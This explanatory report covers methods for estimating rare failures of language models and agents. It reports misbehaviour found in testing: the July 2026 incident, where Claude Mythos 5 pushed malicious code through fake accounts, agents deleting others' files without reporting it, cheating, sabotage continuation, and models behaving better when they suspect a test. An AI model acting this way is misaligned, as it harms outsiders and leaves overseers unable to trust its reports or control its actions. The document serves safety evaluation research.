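| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

#### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. To test it on misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 queries or prompts to forecast results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested only versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which are now old.

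The comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so typical queries determined its forecast. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
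| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest probability of any prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel method was better throughout, but its misuse forecasts were still rough. In the first row, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated this risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. The errors in the fourth row are very small partly because some questions already had a test prompt above 50%. On questions without one, the error was 0.19.

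Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from a model's token probabilities. Harmful information can be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When no test query reached a probability of 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. But 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries is 100,000 responses, ten times the size of the largest deployment in that experiment. The method saves work only if the deployment is far larger than that or the probabilities take little compute to estimate.

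#### Where the line goes wrong

Ten points are few for fitting a tail, the rare, extreme end of a distribution, so the forecast can depend heavily on a single point. In the example above, if the highest test probability had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a million queries would have fallen from 6.5% to 0.13%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

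*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates such noise from errors that more careful fitting cannot fix. If the true tail is heavier than the line assumes, so that extreme values are more common, the forecast will tend to be too low. It can also be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of query. If one query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick to get around a model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none. A million uses of the model would include about 200 such queries, and its responses to ordinary queries may give no evidence of how it would respond to them.

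Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found that overestimates were more common, perhaps because they used a single instruction to generate all their queries about a given substance, which would make the queries more alike than real prompts.

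Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They tested this on language models guarding a password and on a small agent crossing a grid with traps. About 0.15% of the grid layouts contained many traps, so most tests of 96 layouts included no such layout. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 for the grid agent and about 60 for the language models.

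This approach can backfire. In one version of the password experiment without the usual safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks updates that would directly raise a risk score. The grid agent is a small network with a simple task, so its results are only weak evidence about agents built on language models.

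### When scenarios have very different failure rates

If each use is a new scenario drawn at random, the average failure rate is enough to calculate the chance of at least one failure. But people also retry the same request many times, and the average rate then gives the wrong answer.

Suppose 10% of scenarios have a failure rate of 1% per attempt and the other 90% have a rate of 0.001%. The average is about 0.1%. The table shows the chance of at least one failure in k attempts at a randomly chosen scenario, and what that chance would be if every scenario had the average rate.

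| Attempts (k) | Two groups | Every scenario at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 18.6% | almost 100% |
| 100,000 | 67% | almost 100% |

By 1,000 attempts, nearly all the high-risk scenarios have failed and few of the others have, so the average rate badly overstates the risk. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) attributes the same overstatement in pass@k to Jensen's inequality, because the average of (1 − p)ᵏ across scenarios is at least as large as its value at the average p. Extending the flat stretch of the curve understates the risk, because the share of scenarios with a failure stays near 10% for a while but eventually approaches 100%.

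Real scenarios do not fall into two neat groups. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens when the rates form a continuous range. For one scenario with rate p, the chance of no event in k attempts is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Suppose the density of scenarios near p = 0 is C × p^(b − 1), where C and b are positive constants. Since (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp) when p is small, averaging over scenarios gives

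share with no event ≈ C × ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b − 1) dp = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of scenarios with no event. Reducing that share from 50% to 5% takes about 2,150 times as many attempts, compared with 4.3 times if every scenario had the same rate. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law.

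Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and in attempts to get around several models' safeguards with 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so there were no prompts with tiny success rates to slow the curve.

The power law depends on the scenarios with the lowest rates, while Jones and colleagues' forecast depends on those with the highest. A tester therefore needs the whole distribution of rates to predict both how soon failures begin and how far they eventually spread. To predict the spread, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the number of successes in each scenario, including scenarios with none. On artificial data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the error that came from fitting a line to the overall curve.

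### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Importance sampling means running an altered model that fails more often, then giving each failure less weight. If p(run) is the probability of a run under the original model and q(run) is its probability under the altered one, then

failure rate = average over altered runs of [p(run)/q(run) × 1 if the run fails, 0 if not]

Suppose the original agent fails once in 100,000 runs, the altered one fails once in ten, and each failing run is 10,000 times as likely under the altered agent. A test of 1,000 altered runs will produce about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so together they count as about 0.01. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimated failure rate of about one in 100,000 for the original agent. Testing the original agent directly would take about 11 million runs to reach the same precision.

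The estimate is correct on average even when the alteration doesn't make every way of failing more common, but the estimate from a single test can be far off. Suppose half of the original agent's failures come from a route that the alteration doesn't make more common. In 99.5% of tests, that route will not appear, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5%, a single failure counted at full weight will make the estimate about 100 times too high.

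In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an early statement of the problem and tested importance sampling on inputs instead of outputs. They estimated how often small models with one to four layers would make a given token their top choice when fed random text. The true probabilities, measured from 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls. The two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the token, and gave better estimates than the other methods tested.

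In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to a model's responses to a fixed query. They made models less safe by adding a vector to their internal activations. For harmful responses with probabilities around one in 10,000, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling.

Angell and colleagues also showed how much a test with one response per query can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose its most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording also affected the estimates. For one query, a paraphrase raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Even a precise estimate for one wording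 is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in a scenario that users will describe in many ways.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model's weights. For one class of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The events were simple enough that their probabilities were known, and the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

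All these methods need access to a model's internals or token probabilities, which outside testers of closed models usually lack. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an example of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

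They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates how likely a rare output is from the model's internal state on ordinary inputs. Their main version records the activations just before the output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 would give 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare token. A simpler version fits a normal curve to the gap between that token's score and the highest score. The simpler version did barely better than guessing a constant. The main version did better than the simpler one but worse than importance sampling.

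That ranking depends on how one scores the errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a real tester would not have. The activation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats uncorrelated parts of the activations as independent when they may not be.

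Parulekar and Liu's alternative moves towards the rare output through a series of less rare ones. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but one with limited time to investigate alarms might not.

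A more ambitious approach calculates a network's average output from its weights by tracking the statistics of its activations from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops this for simple networks with random weights, which still differ greatly from trained language models.

### Differences between testing and use

Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate in a test can be wrong for deployment if conditions differ. OpenAI researchers measured this error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They had a new model write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model, and counted the misbehaviour to predict how often it would occur after release. They later compared these predictions with the new model's behaviour in use.

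Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming that rates would stay the same. The largest error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

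Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from an earlier model's users. Changes in how people use a model could matter more when the model gains new abilities or tools.

Another difference is that models may recognise a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, extrapolating from more test runs will only give a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests.

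Simulation with real conversations reduces this problem but is still likely to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of catching it is about 10%.

### Agents with long runs

No published study seems to have checked an extreme-value forecast or an importance-sampling estimate on language-model agents that work for hours. Both methods become harder to use as runs get longer.

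The forecast of Jones and colleagues requires a failure probability for each scenario, and estimating one for an agent usually means repeating the whole run. At $100 a run, running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each would cost $10 million. An agent's runs are also not independent if it keeps files or memories from one job to the next. One bad note in a shared memory could cause thousands of failures at once, which a forecast based on separate queries would not predict.

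Importance sampling becomes less precise as runs get longer, because each run's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then 1,000 weighted runs of 100 tokens each are about as informative as 780 equally weighted runs. That number falls to about 82 for runs of 1,000 tokens and to less than one for runs of 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it.

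One of their techniques may help. It uses the altered model only for the opening of a response and then switches back to the original, so the weight stops changing. If agents commit to harmful strategies early, altering just the first few steps might produce enough failures to study. But the alteration would have to lead to the same strategies the original agent sometimes adopts by itself.

Failures that need several steps in a row are also hard to estimate, because the steps may not be independent. Suppose an agent gains extra permissions in one run in 1,000 and, in tests that start with those permissions already granted, deletes important data in one run in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one in 100,000. But an agent that has sought out permissions may already be following a plan that leads to deletion. If half of such runs end in deletion, the real rate is one in 2,000, 50 times the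 estimate.

Yang and colleagues suggest a way to search for such sequences. They would train the altered model towards a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command, and then count only the runs in which the whole sequence occurs. This avoids defining a score for partial progress. The altered model must still sometimes take each important route to the failure. The researchers' experiments did not include agents using tools.

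Simulating an agent's tools is another obstacle. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When the language model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This is good evidence that typical simulated sessions are realistic, but a simulator can pass this test and still leave out an error message that appears once in 100,000 sessions and would trigger a rare failure.

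## How to find strategies that agents adopt rarely

If an agent adopts a harmful strategy in one run in 1,000, a tester who starts every run from the beginning will spend nearly the whole budget watching ordinary behaviour. The tester can find more cases on the same budget by concentrating on runs that have already moved towards the strategy, or on situations that tend to provoke it.

### Multilevel splitting

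Multilevel splitting is a method from rare-event simulation for estimating how often an event occurs. The tester chooses stages that a run must pass through on the way to the event, saves the runs that reach each stage, and starts many copies from there. The event's rate is the product of the shares of runs that reach each stage from the one before, including the final step to the event itself. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses the method for a statistical problem, traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

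Suppose that in 10% of runs an agent opens records it has no permission to see. In 10% of those runs it goes on to alter a record, and in 10% of those it then lies about the change in its report. The probability of the whole sequence is

P(access) × P(alteration, given access) × P(lie, given alteration) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

With 300 runs from the beginning, the tester has only a 26% chance of seeing the sequence even once. Splitting uses the same number of starts differently:

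1. Start 100 runs and save the state of each one that opens the records. About 10 do.
2. Start 100 continuations, 10 from each saved state. About 10 alter a record.
3. Start 100 continuations from those states. About 10 end in a lie.

The tester now has an estimate of one in 1,000 and about ten complete examples to read. If all the saved states at a stage are equally likely to lead to the next stage, the estimate is about as precise as one from 3,400 ordinary runs.

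In practice, some saved states will be more dangerous than others, and continuations from the same state will tend to end alike. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, the method is equivalent to only roughly 1,400 ordinary runs. The ten final examples may also descend from only one or two of the original runs, in which case they show one route to the lie and miss others.

#### Saved states and measures of progress

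To copy an agent partway through a run, the tester has to restore its files, its conversation and any programs it has started. If the agent has emailed a colleague, the tester has to restore the colleague's inbox too, so copying is easiest when the whole environment is simulated. What happens after the copy must also involve some randomness, or the copies will all do the same thing.

Choosing the stages is harder, because every route to the event has to pass through them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tracked how far agents went in simulated attacks on outside software projects. Some agents delivered malicious code without first trying to influence a human reviewer. A tester who made influencing the reviewer a required stage would have missed those attacks and underestimated the rate of attacks.

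Testers can instead score each partial run and use the scores to define the stages. In the version of splitting that Parulekar and Liu built on, the algorithm discards the lowest-scoring samples at each level, copies the rest and randomly changes the copies so that they differ. But a good score is hard to find. The ideal score is the probability that a run will end in the event, given everything that has happened so far. Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of a run, this probability is the rate the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires examples of the event, which the tester lacks.

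*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces the damage a poor score can do. Suppose a tester has 100 partial responses, each standing for 1% of the total probability, and five look suspicious. The method might continue 50 copies from the suspicious group and 50 from the ordinary one. Each suspicious copy then stands for 5%/50, or 0.1%, and each ordinary copy for 95%/50, or 1.9%. If ten suspicious copies and no ordinary ones are harmful, the estimated rate of harm is 10 × 0.1%, or 1%.

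Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the responses. A poor grouping makes it noisier, since a single harmful response from the ordinary group would add 1.9 percentage points to the estimate. Importance sampling draws text from an altered model, but this method draws all of it from the original, so the tester can reuse the same responses after changing the definition of harm. The experiments covered only single responses, and testing an agent's runs would add the difficulties of restoring files and tools.

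### Grouping runs by strategy

An agent running a simulated shop might earn $5,000 in one run by finding cheaper suppliers and $5,000 in another by fixing prices. A tester who looks only at profits will treat the two runs as the same. Grouping runs by what the agent did reveals the difference, and it can keep a splitting search from producing mostly runs that follow the same strategy.

Safety testers could adapt the procedure that Cai and colleagues used to map idea basins to find rare strategies. They could have a language model describe whole runs and compare their approaches, group the runs by approach, and then read at least one transcript from every group. A group with only one run deserves particular attention because it may represent a rare strategy.

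Such groups also give a rough idea of how much the test has missed. By a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next run will show a new strategy is approximately

number of strategies seen exactly once / number of runs

If 200 runs include four strategies that appeared once each, the chance that the next run will show a new strategy is about 2%. This estimate depends on how finely the tester groups runs into strategies. If every change in the order of commands counts as a new strategy, nearly every run will look new, but if "earned money" counts as one strategy, price-fixing will be grouped with every other way of earning money.

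### Branching to find when a strategy becomes hard to leave

After finding a harmful run, a tester can restart the agent from several points in it to see when the harmful ending became likely. Shen and colleagues did this for failures in coding runs. To detect strategy lock-in, the tester also needs to give the agent a reason to change course at each point. Otherwise, an agent that keeps going may have had no reason to stop.

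In this invented example, the tester restarts a run that ended in sabotage, with and without a reminder of the rules.

| Restart from | Continuations that end in sabotage | With a reminder of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning | 1% | 0% |
| Step 10 | 5% | 1% |
| Step 20 | 60% | 10% |
| Step 30 | 95% | 85% |

Sabotage becomes likely between steps 10 and 20, but the agent still usually abandons it when reminded. Sabotage becomes hard to abandon only between steps 20 and 30. A monitor would prevent most of the harm if it interrupted the agent at step 20, but little if it waited until step 30.

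An agent can be much more likely to continue a strategy than to start it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 never did so spontaneously. But when testers gave the models partly completed runs in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

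### The July 2026 incident

An accident in UK AISI's testing led to the most detailed replay study of a harmful strategy. In July 2026, the institute was measuring how well models could break into simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations.

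Agents went beyond their permitted scope in ten of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve its task by permitted means, then decided that it could solve the task through an outside software project. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no connection to the test, into accepting it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model continued after another developer publicly warned about the code, and stopped only when the run reached its token limit. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no actual harm.

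If Mythos 5 takes a course like this in one run in 43, a five-run test has an 89% chance of missing it. Errors in the tests also affected the rate of misconduct. In some tasks, the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack that network in seven of the ten runs with these instructions.

#### What the replay changed

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's follow-up, which Järviniemi and colleagues describe in full. The researchers restarted the worst run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They started from a summary of the work so far, which software substitutes for an agent's context when it fills up. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns while another model simulated its tools' responses.

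The researchers kept the task and the rest of the summary the same, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, Mythos 5 continued it in only 3 of 25 replays.

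The agent therefore kept to its plan despite a great deal of evidence against it but usually dropped the plan when given a direct order, so this is partial lock-in at most. The 95% confidence interval for the disobedience rate (3 in 25) is about 3% to 31%, so disobedience could be rare or fairly common. Adding the same information to summaries from earlier in the run would show whether evidence could ever change the agent's plan.

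XenoSpectrum reports that, in the two assessments, attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. This is consistent with lock-in, although the models that recognised the harm early may have been more cautious anyway.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack, it needed about four added pieces of information on average before it usually answered that the attack was forbidden and would hurt a real person. With more than four, it usually gave that answer when asked but still attacked when left to work, so ignorance does not explain the attacks. A questionnaire about hypothetical attacks would have made the model look far safer than it was.

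Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how models justified treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human developers who use such assistants also keep these files. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments of this kind than any other model, and they always supported the conclusion that let the attack proceed. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the run went on, though the evidence for this had not grown stronger.

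The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was a person, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. The growing confidence during the run is stronger evidence. It suggests that lock-in could occur when an agent that has put effort into a plan interprets new evidence to suit that plan.

#### Other models in the same position

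Six of the seven models in the replay, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But all seven were working from a summary of Mythos 5's run, so they inherited a plan they might never have formed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replay but never delivered malicious code in separate simulated scenarios that began at an earlier point.

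The replay therefore measures only the last factor in a splitting calculation, which is the chance that an agent continues once it reaches this point. Even if that chance is 100%, the overall rate can be very low if agents seldom get this far.

### Automated auditing

Branching starts from a known harmful run, whereas automated auditing looks for new ones by having a model invent and vary scenarios. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic first released in 2025, an auditor model receives a short description of a situation, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the target model acts as it would in a real job. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different reply. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios around it and measures how often the behaviour appears.

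Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to find out whether the July attack was a fluke. They automatically generated 100 varied scenarios and used Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Each scenario gave the agent a hacking challenge with a clearly stated target, and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it most often gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

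| Model | Runs that attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
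| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons behind an agent's rate matter as much as the rate itself. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult. Rerunning the scenarios with an easier attack would be a good next step. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, so its rate might also rise in longer tests.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models. Among Anthropic's models, the attack rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell sharply in later releases, so attack rates don't follow a steady trend with capability.

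Targeted scenarios can also reveal differences that a broad assessment misses. Before the incident, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in these scenarios Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

#### From examples to a rate

The 60% figure comes from scenarios that researchers built to resemble a known failure, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in ordinary work. The same limit applies to any search designed to find failures. In a summer 2026 snapshot of its research, Anthropic describes misconduct by models from six companies, found by looking for it in simulations. Such examples prove that certain strategies exist and give developers something to fix, but counting them doesn't show how often agents adopt those strategies.

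To get one, the tester has to weight each kind of situation by its share of real use:

overall rate = sum of (share of use × rate of misconduct in that situation)

Suppose an auditor finds a situation in which an agent misbehaves in half of runs, and one real job in 500 involves that situation. That situation adds 0.1 percentage points to the agent's overall rate of misbehavior. If the agent also has 299 clean runs on a random sample of other jobs, its rate on those jobs could still be as high as 1%. The overall rate is then between 0.1% and about 1.1%, and most of the uncertainty comes from the other jobs.

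Often nobody knows what share of real use a test scenario represents. An auditor may combine an impossible deadline, a leaked password and a hostile manager, though no one has counted how often these occur together in real jobs. The auditor can then report the example and how often the agent adopted the strategy in that scenario, but has no basis for an overall rate.

An auditor model that writes 100 scenarios may reuse the same few plots, and it may miss the situation that would provoke a rare strategy. Grouping the scenarios and the resulting strategies by similarity would reveal this repetition.

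### Replaying real usage

Testers can use records of real use to find realistic situations and to estimate how common each one is, which they need for weighting. For example, in OpenAI's simulated deployments, a new model continued conversations from an earlier one. Anthropic has done something similar with sessions from its coding tool, Claude Code. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's tests of Mythos Preview, the model took fewer destructive actions than Opus 4.6 when both continued from points in real sessions. In a separate test of destructive actions on live systems, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% of the time.

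A random sample of sessions gives a rate directly but will contain few dangerous moments. Testers can instead search for those moments and weight the results by how often they occur. Suppose one session in 2,000 reaches a point where the agent could delete important data, and the agent does so in 2% of replays from such points. The overall rate is then one in 100,000 sessions. Estimating it this way takes a search of existing logs and a few hundred replays. This is equivalent to splitting with the first stage already done. However, the logs show how often the old model reached such points, and a new model that explores more widely might reach them ten times as often.

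Searching old records also takes fewer resources than making new runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all already known, and nothing else as serious.

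Four in 481 million doesn't measure how often Claude breaks into systems when it can, because some 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them had no apparent opportunity. Errors in the scan also affect the rate. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents because it missed a set of transcripts in which the agent also had internet access.

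### When the model suspects a test

All of these searches can fail if the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose it suspects a test in a share s of runs, misbehaves at rate a when it is suspicious and at rate b when it is not. The tester will measure

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The table assumes that the agent misbehaves in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it is suspicious.

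| Test runs with suspicion | Observed rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

Splitting and branching do not solve this problem, because the copies inherit whatever made the agent suspicious. An auditor that tries increasingly strange scenarios may make the problem worse.

Suspicion of being tested is also central to a disagreement about the July incident. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in both organisations' tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs in the 100 scenarios, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.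 Järviniemi and colleagues also saw signs in the replay that Opus 5.5 held back partly because it suspected a test.

It would help to compare runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which the same model does not, but this would not establish whether suspicion reduces misconduct. The runs can differ in other ways, since a scenario that looks artificial may also make the attack unusually difficult. Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to suspicion. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it described the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but others may reflect suspicions that the model never wrote down. A better experiment would remove the clues that reveal a test, one at a time, and measure whether misconduct rises as suspicion falls.

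Believing that its surroundings are fake can instead make an agent misbehave more often, since it may conclude that nobody will be hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The results were in fact fabricated, so Astra's 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the replay for this reason.

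They nevertheless advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation, because the model can be wrong. In the four earlier incidents that Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems.

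## What averages leave out of safety reports

Developers and testing companies usually publish results as averages, such as the share of runs in which an agent cheated. An average can hide the rare, extreme results that matter most for safety. Recent safety reports describe many such cases in their text, but readers often cannot tell how common they are or whether they come from a few scenarios or all of them.

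### Gray Swan's cheating benchmark

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Each of 20 models gets one score, the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Scores ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

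According to Faisal, the scenarios belong to 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. At least one scenario had more than five runs, because GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% would otherwise be impossible. If no scenario had more than five runs, the lowest possible scores above zero would be 0.8% (one cheating run out of five in a single scenario), 1.0% (one out of four) and 1.3% (one out of three). Each model probably had more than the 125 runs that one variant per scenario would give, but the scores alone do not determine the total.

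Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. At that precision, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, could be due to chance, but not the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

#### Two agents with the same average

An agent that cheats in 4% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, could be cheating occasionally in every scenario or in every run of just one.

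| | Cheats in 4% of runs of every scenario | Always cheats in one scenario, never in the others |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4% | 4% |
| Highest rate in any scenario | 4% | 100% |
| Scenarios with cheating, at five runs each | 4.6 on average | 1 |
| Chance of any cheating in 100 uses of a random scenario | 98% | 4% |

The first agent needs monitoring on every job, but a developer can look for what triggers the problem in the second agent and keep it off that kind of job until the problem is fixed.

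Results for each scenario would easily distinguish the two, even with few runs. If five of 125 runs involved cheating and those five were distributed at random, the chance that all five would be in the same scenario is about one in 9.4 million. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but it could publish results for numbered scenarios without revealing their contents.

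Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment. This breakdown is much more informative than a single average because environments have only two or three scenarios on average. If an agent always cheated in one of two scenarios and never in the other, readers would notice its 50% score for that environment.

The confidence interval may also indicate how the cheating was distributed across scenarios. Testers often calculate such intervals by resampling whole scenarios. With that method, an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never elsewhere would have an interval from 0% to 12%. A lower limit above zero, like the 1.2% for Opus 5.5, would require some cheating in at least four scenarios. But if Gray Swan resampled individual runs instead, the interval would be the same however the cheating was distributed.

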